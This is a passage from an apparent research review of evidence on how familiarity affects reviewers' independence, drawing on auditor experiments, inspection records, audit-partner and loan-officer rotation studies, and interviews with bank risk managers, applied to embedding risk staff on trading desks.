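Token friendliness raised auditors' trust by 26 percentage points, although the managers had done nothing to deserve it. Adding group ties reversed most of that increase. King concludes that group ties can neutralise the bias, and the figures support this if "neutralise" means returning trust to its starting level. But the auditors were already too trusting at that level. Even with group ties, auditors who had become acquainted with their managers trusted them about twice as often as the managers behaved well.

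The group also had a drawback. Auditors who had the group but did not know the manager chose the most defensive option 49% of the time, although only 34% of managers' choices called for it. A risk manager with the same habit would spend time on harmless trades, and the traders might tell her less.

King's main significance tests treat about 200 decisions in each setting as separate observations, although they came from only 11 pairs. Analysing the results by person gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Some students also played the manager in more than one session. The group treatment combined fellowship with the threat of public embarrassment, so there is no way to tell which made the auditors more careful.

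Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, ran two experiments with auditors who had no history with the client. Those who identified with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting. When Bauer made the auditors more conscious of their professional identity (their sense of being auditors), this effect disappeared and they became more sceptical.

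A strong professional identity may do little unless something brings it to mind. In an earlier thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer (2011) found that auditors with stronger professional identities did not agree less with the client, even when he made that identity more salient. This casts some doubt on the idea that professional pride is enough to protect judgement. A second experiment in the thesis used a task with a clear answer, and its results were inconclusive about whether client identity mattered. Identifying with a client may affect judgement only when the answer is ambiguous. If so, the two explanations of the familiarity threat are harder to separate than they appear.

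### How much carries over to years of contact

None of these experiments reproduces the experience of working beside the same trader for two years. The ties in them lasted minutes or existed only in a case the participants read. Bauer's results suggest that attachment can begin quickly, so a short posting does not guarantee independence, but they don't show how much attachment grows over time. The worked example in the previous section assumed that full embedding cuts a reviewer's willingness to act by 70%, and no laboratory result can confirm or correct that figure.

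Longer contact may not always increase bias. King kept auditors from learning what their managers had done until 18 or 19 rounds had passed, to imitate the delay before a bad audit comes to light. Once they found out, trust among the acquainted pairs without a group fell from 68% to 47%. A risk manager on a trading desk often learns within weeks whether a bond sold as promised, and could come to trust the trader less as a result.

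The experiments also differ from real audits in duration and stakes. *Summary of Intended Public Testimony*, submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, objected that psychologists typically study a single judgement that takes minutes, not hours or days. In the studies of legal disputes it cites, participants read 27 pages of material and negotiated for 30 minutes. Real auditors risk lawsuits and their reputations. Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, but reply that such penalties are distant and uncertain, while the pressure to agree with a client is immediate. Both points are reasonable, and deciding between them requires inspection and audit records from real workplaces.

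### What this suggests for embedded staff with a home group

An embedded risk manager may still belong to a central risk department, which gives her a home group outside the desk. The experiments offer some support for this arrangement, but only if she has the group in mind when she makes a decision. An annual conference and a line on an organisation chart probably won't achieve that. It might help if she explains a proposed limit to other risk managers before approving it, or if they regularly discuss how past approvals turned out. These are guesses from short experiments, and fieldwork in army clinics is a better guide to lasting home groups.

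The behaviour of the home group's leader probably matters too. In an experiment described in *Professional skepticism*, auditors with their team identity strongly in mind were more sceptical when the partner in charge was supportive than when the partner was unsupportive. A risk manager who expects no support from her own department in an argument with the head of the desk may gain little from being reminded that she belongs to that department.

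## Inspection and audit records before and after a change of reviewer

Inspectorates and audit firms record who visited each site, when, and what that person reported. Some reviewers cover the same site for years. When a new reviewer takes over, a researcher can compare the two reviewers' reports on nearly the same kitchen, factory or set of accounts.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose one inspector cites five violations at a typical restaurant and another cites eight. If the second takes over from the first, the count will probably rise by three, even if familiarity has no effect. Researchers therefore estimate each inspector's usual strictness from all the sites he visits, and check whether he cites more violations than usual at sites new to him. They also have to allow for improvements at the site and for the reason for changing inspectors. If managers send new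 inspectors to sites they have begun to worry about, the new inspectors will seem more observant than they are.

### Restaurants in Florida

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied hygiene inspections of Florida restaurants. After allowing for differences between inspectors' criteria, they found that a new inspector reports 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector noted on a second visit. Jin and Lee think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones.

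Improvement at the restaurant is a poor explanation for this gap, because the owner has had at least two reports to act on before the new inspector arrives, which should leave fewer violations to find. A stronger rival explanation is leniency, which would lower the old inspector's count just as inattention would. He may still have seen the cracked tile but stopped writing it down, perhaps because the owner had promised to replace it in the spring.

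Attention clearly matters to some extent. An earlier paper, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013), examined a handheld device that reminded Florida's restaurant inspectors of 1,000 possible violations. Inspectors who used it detected 11% more violations. The device did not make them less friendly with restaurant owners, yet its effect was almost as large as that of a new inspector. A good checklist might therefore provide some of the benefit of a new reviewer. It would probably help less with problems that nobody has thought to list, such as the mismatched units that JPL's checklists missed.

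### Factories in supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands pay social auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one of the largest social auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, or about 6.2 instead of the average of 6.5.

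The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. If so, a factory's problems did not determine who visited it. The researchers also estimated the effects of other differences between audits, which readers can compare with the 4%.

| Difference between audits | Change in the number of violations reported |
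|---|---|
| At least one auditor has visited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| All the auditors are women, instead of all men | +0.35 |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | +0.14 |
| It is the factory's second audit, instead of its first | −0.9 |
| It is the factory's fourth audit, instead of its first | −2.8 |

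Who paid for the audit affected the number of violations recorded about twice as much as whether an auditor had visited the factory before. The drop over successive audits was far larger than either effect. Much of that drop may be real improvement, although factories could also have learned what to hide. If a brand always sent the same auditor and recorded violations fell by three, it would be wrong to attribute most of the drop to the auditor's familiarity with the factory.

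Auditors who had worked longer for the auditing company reported more violations, though the gains shrank with time. General experience therefore seems to have made auditors more effective, even though experience of a particular factory made them report less. This is somewhat reassuring for a bank that wants to rotate its risk managers, because they would keep their general skills when they moved.

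The 4% figure could understate the effect of familiarity. A team counted as familiar even if only one member had visited before, so a colleague who was new to the factory may have caught what the returning auditor missed. But the figure covers only reported violations, and a returning auditor may have left out a problem because she had learned that it was harmless.

### Medical device plants and later recalls

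Reviewers produce their own violation counts, so these counts are a poor measure of how good the reviewers are. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) instead examined product recalls after US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. Ball described recalls to Today's Medical Developments as "hard to manipulate".

The researchers linked 4,767 inspections over seven years to 2,863 recalls. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. Inspection results also became less informative. Plants that passed with no action required were normally less likely to have a recall than plants that faced official action, but each further visit by the same investigator removed roughly half of that difference, according to estimates in the paper's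 appendix.

The researchers found no sign that a plant's recent recalls or its last inspection result predicted how often the same investigator returned. They checked this because the FDA might send an investigator back to a plant because it is troubled and he knows it well. Plants whose devices needed the strictest form of approval did get more repeat visits. The main analysis allows for the type of approval, but perhaps not for everything that makes such plants risky. The figure for third visits also rests on only 171 inspections.

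It is less clear how familiarity would cause recalls. If investigators had become lenient, they should have reached the most serious finding, official action, less often on repeat visits. The researchers found no such drop, although their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest one. Siemsen suggests that plant managers relax their standards as they get to know the investigator. Short and colleagues expect returning auditors to concentrate on the areas they highlighted before, which suggests another possibility. A manager who knows that the investigator always checks the sterilisation records can neglect the supplier files with little risk of being caught, even if the investigator is as strict as ever.

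A break between an investigator's visits to the same plant may make a large difference to recall risk. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and these back-to-back visits account for the higher recall risk. In the other 27%, someone else had inspected the plant in between, and this kind of experience was associated with a recall risk about 40% lower. An investigator who returns after a colleague's visit still remembers the plant, but the managers have had to satisfy another person in the meantime. The estimate comes from only 423 visits, so it should be replicated. If it holds, alternating two reviewers who both know a site might be better than repeatedly bringing in new ones.

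*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, used the results to forecast that rotating investigators would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. The forecast assumes that the whole association is causal and that fewer recalls mean safer devices. The second assumption is usually reasonable, but a company can also have fewer recalls because it is slow to admit a fault.

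### Company audits when the partner changes

A company's audit partner can change, or the company can replace its accounting firm. A new partner at the same firm inherits the files and often many of the staff who know the client, while a new firm has to learn almost everything from the beginning. Much of the disagreement in research on auditors comes from treating these two changes as the same.

China is one of the few countries where researchers can follow audit partners from client to client, because audit reports there carry the partners' names, as the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school explains. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), combined these names with records of audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. Outsiders normally see only the corrected figures,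 so the adjustment records give an unusually direct view of what auditors change.

Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the incoming partner's first year after a compulsory change, and they were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year. A fresh look at the client could explain the first result but not the second, because the departing partner had been looking at the same client for years. Lennox and colleagues point to peer review as one benefit of rotation. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read her files has a reason to correct anything that would embarrass her. Another possible explanation, from the models of capture, is that a departing partner has little to gain from doing the client favours.

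This seems to conflict with Winn's experiment, in which auditors put in less effort before a compulsory change of auditor. But the drop was smaller when they risked inspection, and a successor who reads the files also inspects their work.

However, more adjustments do not necessarily mean better audits. A company about to lose a friendly partner might try to get its most aggressive accounting approved first, so the partner would have more to correct without having become any stricter. A new partner might also insist on corrections that a better-informed one would know were unnecessary. Accounting and Business (2018), a magazine for accountants, reported that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. That share means little without a comparable figure for other years.

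American evidence is less favourable to rotation. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used data from the US audit regulator to follow partners at many listed companies. They found no evidence that audits got worse on average the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that they got better when a new partner took over after five years. US auditors may have less scope to do clients favours, or the study's quality measures may miss the errors that show up as adjustments in the Chinese records.

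In *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?*, Firth, Rui and Wu compared several kinds of auditor change in China. They found that auditors were more likely to express formal reservations about a company's accounts after a compulsory change of partner, but only in the country's less developed regions. This suggests that the effect of rotation depends on the setting. If rotation works mainly where other checks on auditors are weak, Lennox and colleagues and Gipper and colleagues could both be right.

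### Company audits when the firm changes

Studies of whole accounting firms, by contrast, long supported keeping the same auditor. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared companies that had used the same firm for two or three years, four to eight years, and nine years or more. Reports were weaker in the shortest relationships than in the middle group, and those in the longest were no weaker than the middle group's. *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (Myers, Myers and Omer, 2003) found that longer relationships were associated with less extreme accruals.

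Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. They depend on estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, so managers can use them to make profits look better or worse. Unusually large accruals may be a sign of manipulation that an auditor failed to stop, but they may also have causes unrelated to the auditor, such as fast growth or trouble at the company.

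This makes the choice of clients a serious problem. If stable companies keep their auditors for fifteen years and troubled ones change every three, audits in the early years of a relationship will involve troubled companies more often than audits in the tenth year, when nearly all the remaining clients are stable. Reports will then seem to improve with time even if no auditor learns anything.

*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (2024) tests for this bias directly. Companies that went on to have long relationships with their auditors already differed from the rest at the start, in ways related to the usual measures of audit quality. There was no evidence that quality changed over time within each pair of company and auditor. This is a strong objection to reading the 2002 and 2003 results as proof that long relationships improve audits, and an equally strong one to simple comparisons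 that blame long relationships for bad audits.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, measured how long misstatements in companies' accounts took to come to light. Errors took longer to surface when the auditor had been with the client longer. Since every company in the comparison had an error to find, the results don't depend on stable companies having fewer errors. But a long-standing client's errors may be subtler, because its auditor has already removed the easy ones.

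Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *External Audit Quality* (2025), a literature review, fairly consistently links better audits to the auditor's size and independence, but calls audit quality "conceptually contested". Adjustments, accruals and the time taken to find an error may each respond differently to a change of auditor, so a null result on one is weak evidence about the others.

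### What a newcomer doesn't know

The best direct evidence on how a new auditor's ignorance affects the work comes from an audit firm's reviews of its own audits. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in a study summarised by IFAC, the international accountancy federation, used internal assessments of 265 US audits. The assessors had looked for deficiencies in up to 55 parts of each audit. Quality was lower in first-year audits and improved soon afterwards. It fell again in very long relationships, but only among privately held clients. This evidence is more convincing than a study of accruals because the assessors examined the auditor's work instead of the client's accounts. However, new clients may be harder to audit than old ones, and the assessors may have been less strict with colleagues than outsiders would have been.

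Gipper and colleagues found that after a compulsory change of partner, audits took more hours while fees fell, and that both changes later reversed. The new partners seem to have made up for what they didn't know by working longer, at the firm's expense. Firms also prepared for the change by having the next partner shadow the current one. That may help explain why quality held up in the United States. A bank could copy the practice by letting two risk managers overlap on a desk for a month or two.

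Losing staff altogether is probably worse than moving them around, because a partner who has rotated to another client can still answer her successor's questions, while one who has left the firm may not. *When auditors walk, clients pay* (University at Buffalo, 2025) reports that higher staff turnover at accounting firms goes with less timely and less accurate audits. Joshua Khavis, one of the researchers, blames the loss of accumulated knowledge. Turnover may not be the cause, though, since badly run offices may both lose people and do poor audits.

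### How companies and partners get around a change

Rotation can help only if it brings in someone new. In China, a partner may return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years were up. Partners who returned also tended to treat these clients favourably, so a company that dislikes its new partner's corrections can apparently wait for the old one to come back.

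This fits poorly with the medical device results, in which recalls were fewer when an investigator returned after a colleague's visit. One likely reason for the difference is that clients pay auditors and can press for a particular partner, while a device maker can't choose its FDA investigator. A break may therefore protect a reviewer's judgement only if the people under review have no say in whether she comes back.

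Some partners also leave early to avoid a compulsory change. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) found that audit quality did not improve in the incoming partner's first year after these nominally voluntary rotations, though it did after compulsory ones. Perhaps the departing partner, who expects to return, picks a stand-in who won't cause trouble. If so, a study that treated every change of partner as a fresh review would underestimate the effect of a truly independent newcomer.

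### Better detection or a stricter newcomer

The worked example in the section on formal models separated noticing a problem from acting on it. Inspection records combine the two, because an inspector writes down only what he both notices and decides to report. The 13% to 18% gap in Florida could come from differences in what inspectors notice, what they report, or both. It could also include trivial faults. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which inspectors new to the job applied every rule strictly because they couldn't yet tell which violations were dangerous. A reviewer new to a site may do the same.

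If a risk manager on the bond desk has stopped noticing problems, a checklist or a second reviewer may be enough. A risk manager who notices problems but lets them pass needs more independence.

To tell these apart, researchers could randomly choose a familiar inspector and a new one, send both to the same site in the same week, and forbid them to confer. Suppose the familiar inspector reports 12 violations, the new one reports 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The familiar inspector has then reported 10 of the new inspector's 15 (67%), and the new inspector has reported 10 of the familiar inspector's 12 (83%). If every reported violation is real and the two inspectors' omissions are unrelated, these percentages estimate the share of the site's violations that each inspector reports, and the site has about 18 violations in all (12 × 15 ÷ 10).

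An expert who didn't know which inspector had written which list could then grade the violations by seriousness. The grades would show whether the newcomer's five extra violations were mostly serious, such as blocked fire exits, or mostly trivial, such as chipped paint, and so whether he was the better inspector or only the fussier one. The two violations that only the familiar inspector found would show how much his knowledge of the site had helped. Researchers could also ask each inspector in confidence what he had noticed but left out, to distinguish inattention from leniency. They would still need to follow the sites long enough to count later injuries, recalls or losses.

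Even that experiment would involve inspectors who visit a site and leave. An embedded risk manager may spend more time in a month with the desk he oversees than a factory auditor spends at one factory in a decade, so his knowledge and attachment could both be much greater than those of any reviewer in these records. Banks' data on loan officers are a closer comparison.

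## Bank data on rotation, risk approval and independent risk departments

Banks keep detailed records of their loan officers' judgements, and those judgements can be checked against later defaults. Loan officers resemble embedded risk staff because they know the people whose risks they assess, but they also recommend how much to lend. An officer who rates a borrower is therefore partly rating her own work, like a risk manager who has helped to redesign a trade.

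### Loan officers who expect a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, used the internal records of a multinational bank in Argentina to follow 1,248 small and medium-sized firms and the 100 loan officers who dealt with them. Every month, each officer rated her borrowers from 1 (safest) to 5.

The bank recommended that no officer stay with a firm for more than three years. In any month of the first two and a half years, the chance of a handover was below 5%. An officer who was still with a firm after 34 months had a 58% chance of handing it over within the next three months. The handover date depended on when she had taken the firm on, not on how the firm was doing, so the researchers could isolate the effect of an approaching handover. To allow for real changes in a firm's health, they compared her ratings with those that other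 banks gave the same firm at the same time.

At the end of the second year, firms that officers rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms they rated 1, once the researchers controlled for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers had been giving good ratings to risky firms, and they downgraded those firms as the handover approached. Ratings by officers who ended up keeping their firms showed the same improvement, so expecting a successor was enough to cause it.

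This is some evidence against the idea that the officers had come to believe in their weak borrowers. An officer who sincerely did so would have had no bad news to report in the third year. Many of these officers seem to have known about the problems and kept quiet. The bank also had a computer rate each firm from its accounts, repayment record and collateral. Those ratings were equally informative throughout, so officers probably kept collecting the documents. They may still have looked harder for soft information as the handover approached, which the computer's ratings would not show.

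Officers had a reason to keep quiet, because bad news about a borrower suggested that they had lent badly. When an officer downgraded a firm in the third year, the bank later gave her 15% fewer firms to manage. If her successor downgraded it soon after the handover, the damage to the first officer's portfolio was two to five times as large, by the paper's estimates. The successor lost nothing by reporting the problem early, since she hadn't made the loan. The first officer therefore did best to hide a problem while it might still go away, then report it before her successor could. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were better established, did not change their ratings as the handover approached.

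The models of capture also predict that officers will behave better before a known departure, but Hertzberg and colleagues doubt that collusion explains their results. If officers had been colluding with borrowers, the bank should have treated a downgrade in the middle of the relationship as a sign of honesty, yet such downgrades hurt officers' careers. The researchers conclude that rotation works because the bank can compare two officers' reports on the same firm. They also suggest rotating officers at random, which would keep the threat of a successor while moving fewer people.

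A successor on the bond desk would therefore do more good if she re-examined her predecessor's approvals and the bank held him responsible for what he had hidden. The bank would also have to punish him less for a bad trade he reported himself than for one he left her to find.

### When the successor cannot check

Rotation had the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) examines loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so loan officers had to rely mainly on soft information, such as whether a farmer seemed honest. Each loan was due in a single repayment after exactly a year, and the bank moved its officers after about three years, so an officer could tell which loans would fall due after she had left.

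Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected stay were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Some of these loans stayed with the original officer because she remained longer than expected. They also did worse than loans that neither she nor the bank had expected to pass to another officer. This suggests that officers chose borrowers less carefully when they expected to leave before the repayment date. If a loan failed after being passed on, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had neglected the borrower.

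Towards the end of their stay, the same officers were less likely to lend to farmers with a previous default on record, which a successor could check. Rotation improves behaviour that leaves evidence but can worsen other behaviour, so Bhowal and colleagues see their findings as compatible with the Argentine ones.

This is a problem for banks that rotate embedded risk staff, because soft information is much of the reason for embedding them. A bank can reduce the problem by keeping simple records. If the bond desk's risk manager writes down how long each large position took to sell, his successor can check whether he approved later requests sensibly, though she will find it harder to check his opinion of a trader's candour.

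### How distant approvers use soft information

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) examines what happens when one person gathers information and another decides. It covers all 424 large corporate borrowers of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer collected each company's financial figures and scored the company from 1 to 7 on matters such as the professionalism of its managers. Under the bank's rules, the application then went to one of five levels for approval, the lowest being the loan officer.

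The rules assigned the level based on facts such as the size of the loan and the company's credit record, before the officer made his assessment. Liberti and Mian controlled for these facts and compared applications handled by the same officer. At the upper three levels, the amount of credit depended much less on the officer's personal scores and much more on the financial figures. Raising a company's personal score by a tenth of a standard deviation increased its credit line by about 7 percentage points less at the upper levels than at the lower two. The same improvement in its financial score increased the credit line by about 8 percentage points more at the upper levels.

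The change came abruptly at the third level, and the reason seems to be where the approvers worked. Second-level approvers always worked in the loan officer's branch, and those at the top two levels never did. At the third level, 17 of the 54 companies had an approver in the officer's branch and 37 had one elsewhere. All third-level approvers had the same rank, but those in the officer's branch gave much more weight to his personal scores.

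A separate risk department may therefore give little weight to an embedded risk manager's impressions. The department may find them harder to interpret from a distance, or he may put less effort into them, as in Stein's model. Trust built up over time seems to help. Upper-level approvers discounted personal scores less when the loan officer had been at the bank for at least seven years, possibly because they had learned how much to rely on him.

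Whether distant approvers made worse decisions is less clear. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between companies approved at high and low levels. But Argentina had a severe economic crisis in 2001, so defaults there are a poor guide to how sensible a loan looked in 1998.

A reorganisation of about 2,000 Indian bank branches gives clearer evidence on outcomes. Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How organizational hierarchy affects information production*, found that branches with more layers of hierarchy lent less, offered more standardised contracts and had worse loan performance. But hierarchical branches did better in areas with high corruption. This roughly matches the trade-off in the formal models, and it suggests that the best arrangement for a bank depends partly on the risk of corruption among its own staff.

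### Requiring a risk manager's approval

The best evidence for a separate risk check comes from mortgage lending. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed 76,372 applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume of their lending and paid risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve safer loans alone, but a risk manager had to approve the rest. The bank separated the two groups using a computer rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

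In May 2009 the bank extended this requirement to more loans. The odds of a newly covered loan defaulting within two years then fell by almost 60% relative to other loans. Defaults in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

Berg also compared loans on either side of the new threshold. Among loans worth 90% to 100% of the home's value, those rated 5 did not need a risk manager's approval, and 4.36% defaulted. Those rated 6 looked riskier and did need approval, yet only 2.54% defaulted. After adjusting for how default rates normally change between ratings, he estimates that risk managers reduced the default rate by 2.8 percentage points.

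Loan officers could have distorted this comparison by altering applications to avoid review. But the bank's system kept their original entries, and when Berg used those to determine which loans should have gone to a risk manager, the estimate was almost the same.

Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Refusing the other 20% could have halved defaults by itself only if the refused loans were about six times as likely to default as the approved ones. That is possible, but loan officers may also have brought better applications because they expected someone to question them. Berg favours a similar explanation in his 2014 slides on *Playing the devil's advocate*. He compares risk managers to the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood, who knew no more than anyone else but whose presence was enough to discourage weak cases. Commenting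 on the paper in *Session on "Risk Management"* (2014), DeYoung called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them.

Two other explanations fit the data less well. If risk managers were just more experienced, their approval should have made more difference to inexperienced officers' loans, but it did not. If loan officers were mainly protecting customers they already knew, review should have reduced defaults more among existing customers, but Berg found no sign of this. Different incentives remain the most plausible explanation, as in Landier and colleagues' model of traders and risk managers.

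The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers, but each covered particular branches, so a loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager by email and telephone. This gave the risk manager a chance to learn how far to trust each officer. A central risk department could assign its staff to trading desks in the same way without moving them onto the trading floor.

Berg compares loans that needed a risk manager's approval with loans that didn't. His results are strong evidence for having a second person with different incentives, but they don't show that the same risk managers would have done worse in the branches. Mortgages are also well suited to review from a distance, because it is easy to document much of the relevant information, such as the applicant's income and the price of the house. Where more depends on soft information, loan officers can respond to a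 separate check by exaggerating, as they did in research by Brown and colleagues that Berg cites.

### Independent risk departments across banks

Studies of whole banks reach conflicting conclusions about powerful risk departments. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used an index to measure how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). Those with high scores in 2006 entered the financial crisis with fewer mortgage-backed securities without government backing. They were also less active in trading derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

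The later journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* reports that companies with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk is the risk of rare but very large losses. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets afterwards.

A cautious board might both give its chief risk officer more power and avoid risky mortgages, so a bank's lower risk could come from the board's caution rather than from the risk department. The 2010 version by Ellul and Yerramilli adjusts for lasting differences between companies and for differences in governance and the chief executive's pay. It also tries to adjust for the possibility that a company's risks influence its choice of controls. These adjustments make the explanation less likely, but a board that becomes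 more cautious may still change its risk department and its investments at the same time.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found almost the reverse. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, after regulators introduced policies to limit risk-taking, and these appointments were associated with greater use of new and untested derivatives. The study covered the 157 largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a summary by the software company Ncontracts.

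The researchers propose two mechanisms, the first of which is the new officers' own aims. The officers presented themselves as able to raise profits, and sought the highest return for a given amount of risk. According to the American Sociological Association, they came to believe that a bank's safety margin did not serve shareholders, and to see derivatives as a way to raise risk to the permitted limits. A risk officer with these aims could be fully independent of the trading desk and still encourage it to take more risk.

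The second mechanism is moral licensing, in which doing something responsible makes people feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, other managers may have felt that someone else was taking care of risk. In an account from the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that this weakened their incentive to police themselves. If so, a bank that creates a separate risk function has to weigh the benefit against any loss of care in its business units. In Berg's mortgage data, any such loss was too small to cancel the benefit of review.

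The appointments may not have caused the rise in derivatives, since banks that planned to trade more of them had good reason to hire a risk expert first. Dobbin (2016), in *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, also points to the influence of other powerful groups, and the paper's full title names chief executives and fund managers.

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if a chief risk officer's power matters more than whether the bank has one. A weak risk officer might reassure other managers without being able to stop them, whereas a senior one backed by an active committee could stop them. Neither study tests this directly, and differences in their samples and measures could also explain the conflict.

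### What the studies compare

Ellul and Yerramilli's index combines the chief risk officer's rank and pay with features of the board's risk committee. Two banks could have the same score even if one kept its risk managers on the trading floor and the other kept them in a different city. The index therefore measures the risk function's authority more than its staff's closeness to traders. The other studies test different parts of the choice between embedding risk staff and keeping them separate.

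| Study | What differed between the cases | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Hertzberg and colleagues | How soon a successor was likely to arrive | Willingness to report bad news |
| Bhowal and colleagues | Whether a loan would outlast the officer's stay | Effort when a successor can't check |
| Liberti and Mian | The approver's rank and branch | Use of soft information at a distance |
| Skrastins and Vig | Layers of hierarchy in a branch | Lost information against protection from corruption |
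| Berg | Whether a risk manager had to approve | Value of a second person with different incentives |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Rank, pay and committee structure | Authority of the risk function |
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer | The risk function's aims and its effect on other managers |

None of these studies randomly assigned risk staff to sit with a business unit or apart from it. Liberti and Mian come closest with their 54 third-level approvals, but in that comparison the people judging the loans moved closer or further away while the loan officers who gathered the information stayed where they were. To test embedding, a bank could use an arrangement like the one in Berg's study, place a random half of its risk managers in the branches, and leave their pay, reporting line and power to refuse loans unchanged.

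## Interview studies of risk managers inside banks

Researchers have interviewed risk managers and surveyed the people around them to find out how risk managers first hear about problems and why a trader would choose to tell them. Loan records don't contain this information, though they can show that a second approver reduced defaults.

Power, Ashby and Palermo (2013) describe in detail the contact between risk staff and business staff in *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*. They spent 18 months studying how banks and insurers in the United Kingdom were trying to change their risk culture after the 2008 financial crisis. Risk culture is a loose term for the shared habits and attitudes that affect how an organisation takes and controls risks.

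### Who spoke to the researchers

Power and colleagues spoke with 61 people for about 49 hours. Most of those inside financial firms held senior posts in risk management. The others included consultants, regulators and, for comparison, staff at an airline and an industrial company. Only 12 people came from the four participating banks, and they accounted for about ten and a half hours of conversation. The researchers spent seven hours with the airline's safety staff, more than twice as long as with any one bank. Much of their best detail about contact comes from insurers.

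Power and colleagues also sent questionnaires to members of two professional bodies. One went to about 80,000 people in insurance and related work and drew 2,258 replies, and the other went to 5,000 management accountants in finance and drew 89. With response rates below 3%, these surveys are a poor guide to the whole industry, and the researchers make little direct use of them. Four firms ran shorter internal surveys, which drew between 18 and 84 responses. At three of these firms, the researchers then discussed the results with a group of managers.

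Every firm had to agree to take part, and the researchers adjusted the internal surveys to suit each chief risk officer. A bank whose traders routinely ignored its risk staff would probably have been less willing to admit the researchers. Power and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly through risk departments and learned little about what the people taking the risks thought of the reforms. Their interviews are therefore good evidence of what risk managers were trying to do and what got in their way, but weaker evidence of whether the risk managers succeeded.

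### Different ways of staffing the boundary

The firms were generally centralising risk management. Before the crisis, scattered risk departments at several banks had been unable to add up the firm's exposures. Yet few of the practitioners Power and colleagues met thought about the three lines of defence in their pure form, and several were trying to move risk staff closer to the business while they strengthened the central risk function.

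| Organisation | Arrangement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer with a new group chief risk officer | Planned to place a risk chief in each division's management team, with a second reporting line to the centre | To combine closeness with independence |
| Another insurer | Wanted to place risk staff inside businesses with looser controls, such as recent acquisitions | To strengthen control where the centre had least of it |
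| An international retail bank | Added a second chief risk officer and a small oversight team that reported to the board | To separate oversight from the local chief executive |
| A banking and insurance group | Put senior group executives on the boards of its business units and wrote new central rules | To avoid another crisis like the one in which managers had overridden warnings |

The retail bank's oversight team, unlike the bank's ordinary risk department, could carry out "deep dives", detailed investigations of any part of the business. The team usually began one when it doubted the information it had received or when a regulator took an interest. This power partly solves a problem with separating the finder from the judge, because a judge who can investigate for herself doesn't have to accept the finder's account, although she still has to suspect that something is missing to start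 looking.

The team consisted of experienced risk staff, ideally with some time in the business. One member said colleagues with an "audit mindset" found it hard to deal with business staff. A bank that creates a separate unit may therefore still need to recruit people who have worked closely with the business.

### Adviser and police officer

The chief risk officer of a regional building society told the researchers that she didn't know whether she was a police officer, a friend or a critic. She had to persuade colleagues to confide in her but might later have to act against them because of what they had said. The difficulty is greatest for an embedded risk manager, who depends most on such conversations. If he reports a bond trader for something she mentioned over coffee, he may stop one bad trade but no longer be told about others.

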